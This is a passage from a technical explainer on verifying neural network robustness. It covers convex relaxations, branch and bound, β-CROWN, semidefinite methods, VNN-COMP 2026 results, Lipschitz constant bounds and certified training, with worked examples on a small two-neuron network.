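Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that many methods share this limit. DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all compute approximate solutions to the linear program. Other methods attach Lagrange multipliers to the original, unrelaxed problem and bound that instead, but Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU and most other common activations, the best bound these methods can give is exactly the same as the linear program's.

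To measure how much a perfect solution would help, they then solved the linear programs to optimality for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from an existing fast method. Gradient attacks found adversarial examples only at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. The true limit of robustness lies between the two radii, so weak attacks could explain part of this gap. However, the relaxation also fell well short of the true answer on networks where an exact solver computed it. Better algorithms for the same linear program would therefore have helped little.

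*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle uses only the range of a, so it ignores how a depends on the neuron's separate inputs. In the two-neuron network, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, so h₁ is at most 1 + x₂. Similarly, h₂ is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier adds only the ones that its current solution violates. On a standard set of test networks, a fast propagation method built on these inequalities verified more than the best possible triangle-based method.

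### What intervals can represent

Interval bounds are looser still, but a network's designer can choose weights that make them tighter. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function f on a compact set and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds match the range of f to within δ on every box in the set. If f ranges from l to u on a box, the computed interval contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ].

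The same researchers proved two negative results in 2021:

- For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over these points that interval analysis cannot prove.
- For any radius α below 1, there is a set of O(1/α) points, separated by distance 2 and with robust radius α, that interval analysis cannot prove any network with one hidden layer to classify robustly.

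The 2020 theorem and the three-point theorem don't contradict each other. The first is about choosing a network for a given function, while the second shows that a given network has a specification on which the analysis fails.

In 2024, Baader, Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues proved a similar limit for triangle relaxations. If a function of several variables is convex, monotone and piecewise linear, such as max(x₁, x₂), no ReLU network expressing it allows triangle relaxations to find its exact range on every input box.

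### Branch and bound

When a relaxation cannot decide a specification, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and relax each one separately. Each case allows fewer values, so its bounds are usually tighter. Li and colleagues describe the order in which α,β-CROWN works:

1. Run a gradient attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bound proves the specification, stop.
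3. Otherwise, split the problem into two cases that together cover it, and put both on a list.
4. Take a batch of cases from the list, bound each one, and discard those that the bound proves. Split the others and put the new cases on the list.
5. Repeat step 4 until the list is empty, which proves the specification, or until time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown".

During step 4, the verifier also searches the smaller cases for counterexamples. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cases at once.

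**Splitting inputs.** Splitting the two-neuron network's input box at x₂ = 0 lowers the upper bound from 3 to 8/3. In the half where x₂ is positive, a₁ ranges from −1 to 2 and a₂ from −2 to 1. The upper lines for these ranges give y ≤ x₁ + x₂/3 + 4/3, which is at most 8/3. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry.

Splitting at x₁ = 0 also gives 8/3 overall, with a bound of 4/3 where x₁ is negative and 8/3 where it is positive. If the goal is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, this split proves it for the negative half, while the split at x₂ = 0 proves it for neither half. Splitting the positive half again at x₁ = ½ gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, both below 2.5, which completes the proof.

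Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which input to split. The simpler rule picks the input with the widest range, and the second picks the one with the largest |pᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), the absolute value of its coefficient in the current linear bound times the width of its range. In the example, the original bound on y was x₁ + 2, so the second rule correctly chooses x₁. They say the second rule usually works better, but not always.

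The linear bound can also show which part of a case needs no further work. Here x₁ + 2 is at most 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ ½, so the verifier can remove that region. Recomputing the bound on the rest gives 2.4, which completes the proof without any split. Clip-and-Verify, which α,β-CROWN added in 2025, removes proved regions from cases and tightens the ranges of the hidden neurons. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it cut both problem size and running time by over 50% on one set of stability proofs.

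**Splitting neurons.** A verifier can also treat a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≤ 0 as separate cases, which makes the first ReLU linear in each. When a₁ ≥ 0, we have h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so splitting only the first neuron leaves the overall bound unchanged. Splitting the second neuron as well makes every case linear and gives the exact maximum, 2. A verifier may therefore have to split several neurons before the bound improves.

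Neuron splitting is complete for ReLU networks because fixing the state of all N neurons leaves at most 2ᴺ cases. Input splitting can fail when a specification has no margin. For example, no finite number of input splits with single-neuron linear bounds is enough to prove y ≤ 2. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, y equals 2 and a₂ equals 0, so a₂ takes both signs in every box containing that corner. The second neuron therefore stays unstable in those boxes, and the bound stays slightly above 2.

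Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, as Ladner and colleagues report.

The time neuron splitting takes depends on how many neurons are unstable, which can vary between networks that compute the same function. A program called Relusplitter generates hard test problems by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the outputs stay the same. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 Relusplitter problems, while PyRAT solved 94.

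### Carrying split constraints with β-CROWN

Fixing a neuron as active makes its ReLU linear and also restricts the inputs to those with a ≥ 0. Linear bound propagation doesn't use this restriction on its own, because its quick formula for the minimum of a linear function needs a simple input set such as a box. Ignoring the restriction is sound but can be very loose. When both neurons of the example are active, y = 2x₁, which has a minimum of −2 over the full box. But this case contains only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0, so y is never negative.

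β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, brings the restriction back with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the case where both neurons are active, β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ cannot be negative, so subtracting it keeps the lower bound valid:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which is the exact minimum. For a neuron fixed as inactive, the verifier adds βa instead of subtracting it. Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. This lets it process many cases in parallel without calling a linear programming solver for each one.

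### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

A mixed-integer linear program combines linear inequalities with some variables that must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], a variable z records whether the neuron is active (1) or inactive (0):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uz and h ≤ a − l(1 − z).

These inequalities force h = a when z = 1 and h = 0 when z = 0. If z may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle again. A solver therefore starts from the same linear program as before and closes the gap by branching on z.

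General-purpose solvers can be slow when a problem needs case splitting. When Katz and colleagues gave eight ACAS Xu problems to the commercial solver Gurobi, it quickly solved the three that needed no case splitting and timed out on the rest. Tight ranges [l, u] help, and α,β-CROWN computes them with α-CROWN before using mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Salman and colleagues note that running times depend strongly on how the network was trained.

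A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing anything the verifier still needs to examine. Suppose again that we want to prove y ≤ 2.5. When both neurons are active, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, so this case contains no counterexample and we can exclude it by adding the cut z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. The encoding already guarantees h₁ ≤ 2z₁ and h₂ ≤ 2z₂, so y ≤ 2(z₁ + z₂) ≤ 2 throughout the remaining relaxation, which completes the proof.

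α,β-CROWN includes two methods that use cuts. GCP-CROWN (2022) gives each cut its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits, and BICCOS (2024) derives new cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. NeuralSAT, another competition tool, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a related technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of neuron states, it records that combination so that it can skip other cases containing it.

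### Semidefinite relaxations

The relaxations above use linear inequalities. Semidefinite programming can also use products of variables, which capture relations between neurons. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out the usual construction. The equation h = max(0, a) is equivalent to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0.

The solver puts the products of all pairs of variables into a matrix and treats each entry as a separate unknown, so the quadratic equation becomes linear in the entries. A matrix of actual products has rank one. The relaxation drops this requirement and only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any linear combination of the variables, when computed from the matrix, is never negative.

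For the two-neuron network, let d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the quadratic equations of both neurons and rearranging gives

(y − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

Therefore y ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is the tightest bound the relaxation can give. It is lower than the bound of 3 from the triangles but above the true maximum of 2.

Tighter relaxations of this kind add constraints on the matrix. In the solution that reaches 2.41, the entry for (h₁ − a₁)(h₂ − a₂) is about −0.21, although neither factor can be negative. A doubly nonnegative relaxation requires the entry for every product of nonnegative quantities to be nonnegative, which rules out this solution and lowers the bound. Complete positivity is an even stricter condition that makes the bound exact, but checking whether a matrix satisfies it is NP-hard.

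*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on small random networks with two inputs. It replaced the relaxation's large matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, which leaves far fewer unknowns. On a network with 10 hidden neurons, the result matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite bound was often loose. The smaller problem isn't convex, though, so a solver can stop at a local optimum that is not a valid bound. Checking for this requires a second semidefinite program as large as the one the reduction was meant to avoid. Without the reduction, a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The method is therefore still limited to networks far smaller than those α,β-CROWN handles, and exact solvers can already handle the small ones in these tests.

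*SDP-CROWN* (2025) instead brings some of this tightness into linear bound propagation. It helps most when the input set is an ℓ₂ ball, because ordinary propagation relaxes each neuron as if the inputs filled the surrounding box. For −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on a disc of radius 1, ordinary propagation gives the lower bound −½(x₁ + x₂) − 1. The constant is −1 because the bound must also hold at the corners of the box, which lie outside the disc. *SDP-CROWN* keeps the slope and raises the constant to −0.71, a factor of √2 tighter. The bound's minimum over the disc rises from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the function's true minimum there. With n neurons, the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n.

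### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

The annual competition compares these methods on a common set of instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Teams choose between cloud machines that cost the same. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

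| Tool | Place | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, solved 94% of the instances. Vibecheck was new and solved 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, star sets, slope optimisation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It gave no wrong verdicts in the regular track.

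SuperSimple, a baseline verifier designed by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks had removed instances that CROWN alone could prove. On ACAS Xu, which wasn't filtered this way, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true specifications.

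Several benchmarks remain hard. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic sign instances, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. The activation in these networks is the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and is difficult to enclose tightly between two lines. On a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the best tool solved 38 of 60 instances. Kaulen had chosen these instances to be difficult, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of them within 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the best tool solved 160 of 200 instances.

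A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those instances allow changes to only a few pixels. It solved only 123 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and Vibecheck solved 111. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer instances and received full marks, even though it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all transformer instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

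## Computing and using the Lipschitz constant of a network

A bound on the Lipschitz constant turns one run of a network into a statement about every nearby input. Suppose f has one output, and L bounds its Lipschitz constant on a ball with centre c and radius r. Then every x in the ball satisfies

f(c) − Lr ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c) + Lr.

The hard part is finding an L that is small but certain to be large enough.

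For a ReLU network with one output, L is the largest gradient norm on any linear piece. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the norm used for the gradient depends on the norm used for the inputs. If we measure input changes in the Euclidean norm, we use the gradient's Euclidean norm. If we measure them in the maximum norm, ℓ∞, we use the gradient's ℓ₁ norm, because every input coordinate can change by the full amount at once.

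The two-neuron network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) has four linear pieces, with gradients (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The largest ℓ₁ and Euclidean norms of these gradients are both 2, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 2 whether input distances are measured in the maximum norm or the Euclidean norm. At the centre of the input box, y = 0. The box is a ball of radius 1 in the maximum norm, so y lies in [−2, 2]. The smallest Euclidean ball containing the box has radius √2, which gives a looser bound of about [−2.83, 2.83]. The true range is [0, 2].

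### The certified radius of a classifier

Let a classifier's margin m be the difference between its highest score and the runner-up. If the vector of scores has Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, the difference between any two scores has a constant of at most √2L, because subtracting one coordinate from another can stretch a vector by a factor of up to √2. An input change of length δ therefore reduces the margin by at most √2Lδ, and the label cannot change as long as

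δ < m/(√2L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues used this formula in 2018 to train classifiers with larger certified radii.

Goubault and Putot's small classifier gives the scores 2 and 0 at the input (1, 0), so the margin is m = 2. Its Lipschitz constant is L = 2, and the certified radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71. No larger radius would keep the margin positive, because the two scores are equal on the line x₁ = x₂, which is exactly 1/√2 from the input. A Euclidean ball of this radius contains every shift of up to 0.5 per coordinate, while interval bounds proved the classification only for shifts of up to 0.25.

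If L holds only on a ball of radius ε around the input, the certified radius cannot exceed ε. A larger ball raises this limit but usually raises L too, so it makes sense to try several values of ε and keep the largest certified radius.

### Multiplying layer norms

The oldest bound multiplies the constants of the layers. It comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples. When the input of a layer changes by r, the bias cancels out of the difference and ReLU cannot enlarge it, so

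‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖r‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In the maximum norm, this is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Both layers of the two-neuron network have norm 2, so the product is 4 and the range is [−4, 4]. Like interval bounds, the product doesn't reflect that no input change can move both neurons by the maximum amount. In the Euclidean norm, each layer has norm √2 and the product is 2, which is exact.

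The Euclidean norm of a matrix W is its largest singular value. The usual way to compute it is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose, rescaling it after each step. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, used the automatic differentiation in deep learning software to extend the method to convolutions without writing out their huge matrices. The power method approaches the true norm from below, so a sound verifier must account for the remaining error.

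The product can be very large. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues found bounds between 2.75 and 11 for eight layers. Their product is about 790,000, even without counting the network's normalisation layers. They stressed that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

Activation functions other than ReLU contribute their own factors to the bound. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid's constant as 1, but Luo and colleagues show that it is 1/4. Using 1 is sound, but in a network with five sigmoid layers it makes the bound 4⁵, or 1,024, times larger than using 1/4 does.

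### Following the gradient through the network

A tighter bound has to consider the layers together. The chain rule gives the gradient, or for several outputs the Jacobian matrix, as

W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of one layer's activations. For ReLU, the slopes are 0 or 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm this product reaches for any input. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, by reduction from minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. According to Luo and colleagues, later work by Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis showed that even approximating the constant is hard, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

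The product of layer norms is exact only if each matrix and the activations after it send the direction the matrix stretches most to the direction the next matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the others, the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π for each activation layer. For a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the overestimate is a factor of about π⁴, or nearly 100.

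Their method SeqLip recovers part of this loss by finding, for each pair of consecutive layers, the pattern of slopes that gives the largest norm. It tries all patterns when a layer has at most 20 neurons and uses gradient ascent on wider layers. The ascent came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check it, but it can stop below the maximum, so the result for wide layers is not a guaranteed upper bound. SeqLip's estimates were up to eight times tighter than the product, though still extremely large for AlexNet.

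Fast-Lip, which Lily Weng and colleagues published in 2018, bounds each entry of the gradient over an input region. It first determines which neurons are always active, always inactive or unstable in that region. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are unstable and have slopes s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. The gradient is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), so its entries are at most 2 and 1 in absolute value. Adding these limits gives L = 3 in the maximum norm. This bound exceeds the true value of 2 because the entries cannot reach their limits at the same time.

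For a ReLU network on a bounded region, a mixed-integer program can find the exact constant. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP (2020) represents each unstable neuron with a binary variable, much as the verifiers in the previous section do, but maximises the norm of the gradient instead of an output. It handles the maximum and ℓ₁ norms. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) also lists branch and bound among the exact methods and notes that they all take exponential time. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, considers exact local computation feasible only for small networks.

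### LipSDP

LipSDP, by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues (2019), avoids enumerating the slopes by expressing what they have in common as quadratic inequalities. A small example shows why this helps. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The true constant is 1, but each layer has Euclidean norm √2, so the product is 2.

Suppose x changes by d, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the two neurons' outputs. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and by no more than its input does, so

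p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by p + q. Adding twice each of these nonnegative terms to the square of p + q gives

(p + q)² ≤ (p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q) = d² − (p − q − d)² ≤ d².

The output therefore never changes by more than the input, and the bound is exactly 1.

For a general activation whose slope lies between α and β, the inequality for one neuron is

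(Δh − αΔa)(βΔa − Δh) ≥ 0,

where Δa and Δh are the changes in its input and output. LipSDP multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative number λ and adds them all to ‖Δy‖² − t‖Δx‖², where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. If the total can never be positive, then ‖Δy‖² ≤ t‖Δx‖², and √t bounds the Lipschitz constant. The total is a quadratic form, so this condition is a matrix inequality, and a semidefinite solver can look for the multipliers that give the smallest t. For the two-neuron network, λ = 4 for both neurons gives t = 4 and L = 2, which is exact.

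The matrix has a block for every layer, so LipSDP soon becomes too slow for deep networks. One remedy is to use the same multiplier for every neuron in a layer. Another is to split the network into shorter ones and multiply their constants, which reintroduces some of the looseness of the layer product.

### ECLipsE and local constants

Only neighbouring layers share entries in LipSDP's matrix, so ECLipsE, which Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, replaces the large matrix inequality with a sequence of small ones, each involving two consecutive weight matrices. Each step passes the next one a matrix that summarises all earlier layers. The running time grows linearly with depth. Splitting the inequality does not itself loosen the bound, but ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers before it has processed the whole network, so its bound can be looser than LipSDP's.

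According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments. The paper also covers EP-LipSDP, which turns the problem into an optimisation over eigenvalues with the same optimal bound.

The methods from LipSDP onwards bound the slope over all possible inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restrict the calculation to a ball around one input. They work through the network in order:

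1. Run the network at the centre of the ball to find each neuron's input value there.
2. Bound how far that value can move, by multiplying the neuron's own Lipschitz constant by the radius.
3. Use the resulting range to narrow the bounds on the activation's slope.
4. Solve the small matrix problem for this layer, and continue with the next.

Step 2 applies the formula f(c) ± Lr to every neuron. Step 3 can make a large difference. For example, the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 in general, but between 0.010 and 0.071 when the input is between 2 and 3. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign has a constant slope of either 0 or 1.

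The new method's most striking results are on random networks with five inputs. On one with 40 layers of 100 neurons, its most accurate version gave a bound over 10⁷ times smaller than LipSDP's, and on one with 60 layers of 120 neurons, the bound was over 10⁹ times smaller. These comparisons favour the new method because LipSDP's bound covers all inputs and LipSDP had to split the networks into ten-layer pieces to finish within an hour. The largest gains came where the network was nearly flat around the chosen input.

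Local Lipschitz bounds can depend strongly on the size of the region they cover. In a test on a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of layer norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the centre of the test region was 0.0015. The local bounds fell towards 0.0015 as the radius of the ball around that centre shrank from 5 to 1/3125. No valid bound can be smaller than the gradient norm at the centre, so the bounds for the smallest balls are close to the best possible.

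The gains were smaller on a trained network. Xu and Sivaranjani computed certified radii for 20 images using an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, trained to have small gradients. The product of layer norms was 236, so a margin of 10 would certify a Euclidean radius of 0.03. Local constants made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger.

### What a single number leaves out

The table collects the bounds for the two-neuron network over its input box.

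| Method | Norm | L | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | maximum | 4 | [−4, 4] |
| Fast-Lip | maximum | 3 | [−3, 3] |
| Exact constant | maximum | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| Product, LipSDP or exact constant | Euclidean | 2 | [−2.83, 2.83] |

Boxes gave [0, 4] for the same network, and linear bounds gave [0, 3]. The Lipschitz ranges have worse lower ends because they extend equally far on both sides of f(c). Here f(c) is a minimum, but L doesn't show whether the output rises or falls.

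The Lipschitz bounds compare better at the upper end. Even the product of Euclidean norms gives 2.83, which is less than the upper bound of 3 from relaxing each ReLU separately with the best possible triangle. Intersecting the Lipschitz range with the range from boxes gives [0, 2.83] and takes little more computation than two matrix norms. With the exact Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, the intersection is [0, 2], the true range.

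L also gives the same bound for input changes in every direction. Where both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, so x₂ has no effect, but L allows a change in x₂ to move the output as much as an equal change in x₁. The linear bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 depends only on x₁ and shows, for instance, that y is at most 1 wherever x₁ is −1.

The layer product also doesn't depend on the biases. If we subtract 10 from both neurons' inputs, the network outputs 0 on the entire box, and interval bounds prove this. Its global Lipschitz constant is still 2, because the steep pieces have only moved to larger values of x₁, but its local constant on the box becomes 0.

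### Searching for extreme outputs

A verifier can make up for a loose Lipschitz bound by evaluating the network at more points. DeepGO, which Wenjie Ruan, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska presented in 2018, uses this idea to find the minimum and maximum of a network's output to a chosen accuracy. Between two evaluated points a and b on a line, the output cannot fall below

(f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2,

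because it can descend from each end with a slope of at most L.

On the line x₂ = 0, the two-neuron network computes y = 2max(0, x₁). Its values at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 are 0 and 2. With L = 2, the formula gives a lower bound of −1 on y between these points. The two descending lines meet at x₁ = −0.5, so the search evaluates the network there and finds y = 0. Applying the formula to the intervals on either side raises the lower bound to −0.5. The minimum therefore lies between −0.5 and 0, and further evaluations narrow this gap. The search finds the maximum in the same way, with the signs reversed.

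DeepGO handles several inputs by nesting such searches, one per input. It only has to know L and run the network, so it also works for activations that are hard to enclose between lines. But the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With L = 2 and a box like this one, a plain grid needs about 20 points per input to guarantee an accuracy of 0.1. That is 400 evaluations for two inputs, 3.2 million for five, and far too many for an image.

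### Replacing a network with a polynomial

ReachNN (2019), by Chao Huang and colleagues, replaces a network controller with a polynomial, because existing reachability tools can propagate polynomials through a plant's equations. The result is sound only if the polynomial comes with a remainder, an interval that covers its difference from the network. ReachNN uses the network's Lipschitz constant to bound this difference.

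ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of the network's values at evenly spaced points. The weights concentrate around x, so the error depends on how far the function can change over the distances to nearby points. For one input ranging over an interval of width w, a polynomial of degree d has an error of at most

Lw/(2√d).

With L = 2 and w = 2, degree 16 gives a remainder of ±0.5, and halving it requires degree 64. ReachNN can also estimate the remainder more tightly by comparing the polynomial and the network on a grid of points, then using Lipschitz constants again to bound the error between those points.

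### Estimates from sampled gradients

DeepGO and ReachNN are sound only if L is at least as large as the true constant. Sampling cannot guarantee this, because the gradient norm at any input where the network is differentiable is a lower bound on the true constant, and so is the largest of many such samples. If the steepest part of the network occupies one ten-thousandth of a ball, 1,000 random samples from the ball miss it about 90% of the time. Constants estimated from measurements of a physical system can be too small for the same reason.

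CLEVER, another 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, tries to extrapolate beyond the samples. It estimates how far an input must move before a classifier changes its label:

1. Sample inputs in a ball around the original one, and compute the gradient of the difference between two class scores at each.
2. Record the largest gradient norm in each batch of samples.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit.
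4. Take the fitted upper limit as the Lipschitz constant, and divide the margin by it.

Luo and colleagues say that CLEVER scales to large networks and often gives tight estimates, but provides no formal certificate. If the fitted limit is too low, the estimated radius is too large.

Ian Goodfellow made this criticism in a 2018 report, arguing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His main concern was gradient masking, in which a network has tiny gradients at almost every input but is still easy to fool. For example, a classifier that first rounds the input's pixel values has a zero gradient almost everywhere, although its output jumps where the rounding changes. CLEVER would then compute a large safe radius that does not exist.

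Weng and colleagues replied later that year with an extension for networks with a non-differentiable step. It replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so the sampled gradients reflect the classifier that follows it. This handles known preprocessing steps like rounding, but the estimate is still not a certificate, because the samples can miss the steepest region.

### Attention has no global constant

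Standard dot-product attention, the operation at the centre of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Two tokens, each a single number, are enough to see why. Suppose the tokens are x₁ and x₂ and all weights are 1. The first output is an average of x₁ and x₂, in which softmax assigns the weights according to the scores x₁² and x₁x₂. At x₁ = 0, both scores are 0 and the tokens get equal weight. The derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is then

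½ + x₂²/4.

This is 25.5 at x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 at x₂ = 100. A small change in x₁ shifts the weights, and that shift changes the output more when the tokens are further apart.

Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that the constant is unbounded in general. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that every bound must therefore restrict the inputs to a limited region. According to the paper, this isn't a serious limitation, because the inputs used in practice are bounded anyway.

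Luo and colleagues compare three local bounds. One from 2024, by Hu and colleagues, contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. Another from the same year, by Valérie Castin and colleagues, is much tighter for long sequences. If all tokens have norm at most r, it is

√3‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²r⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where W_V is the matrix that produces the values and A combines the query and key matrices. For large r, it grows in proportion to r²√n.

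The third bound, from *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), also uses the attention weights. When a token attends to only one other token, small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. The weights are most sensitive when two tokens each receive half the attention. The new bound grows faster with n in the worst case, but it was tighter than earlier bounds on 5,000 ImageNet images, which the vision transformer ViT-L processes as sequences of 196 tokens. However, it applies to the Jacobian at a particular input, so certifying a region requires bounding the attention weights throughout it.

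Bounding a whole transformer requires combining the bound for each attention layer with bounds for the rest of the network. Each residual connection computes x + φ(x), whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. A transformer with 12 blocks usually has 24 such connections. Even if every φ had a constant of 1, multiplying these bounds would give 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) controls the Lipschitz constant through the design of the network. Its version of attention has a constant of at most 1 when all queries, keys and values have unit norm, but this bound is not guaranteed for larger norms. Other architectures are built from 1-Lipschitz layers, so the product of the layer constants is at most 1.

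## Training networks so that their bounds are tight

The tightness of a verifier's bounds depends on the network as well as the method. For example, if an input x lies between −1 and 1, the neuron h = max(0, x + 1) has range [0, 2]. The output h − 1 equals x, and interval bounds give its exact range, [−1, 1]. If we add an identical neuron h′ and change the output to 2h − h′ − 1, the network still computes x, but its interval bounds widen to [−3, 3]. This happens because the width of the bounds depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, even though the positive and negative weights partly cancel in the function.

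Training can avoid weights that make a network's bounds loose. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist, and certified training uses gradient descent to search for them.

### Descending on a worst-case loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising a loss that is small when the true class scores well above the others. With two classes and a margin m, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). To make the classifier robust, we would like to minimise the largest loss in a ball around each training image, but finding that maximum is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by a gradient attack, which can be too low. Certified training uses an upper bound instead:

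1. Take a training image and form the box of radius ε around it.
2. Propagate the box through the network with interval bounds.
3. Combine the lower bound on the true class's score with the upper bounds on all the other scores.
4. Calculate the loss for these worst-case scores. No input in the box has a higher loss.
5. Differentiate this loss with respect to the weights, take a small step downhill and continue with the next images.

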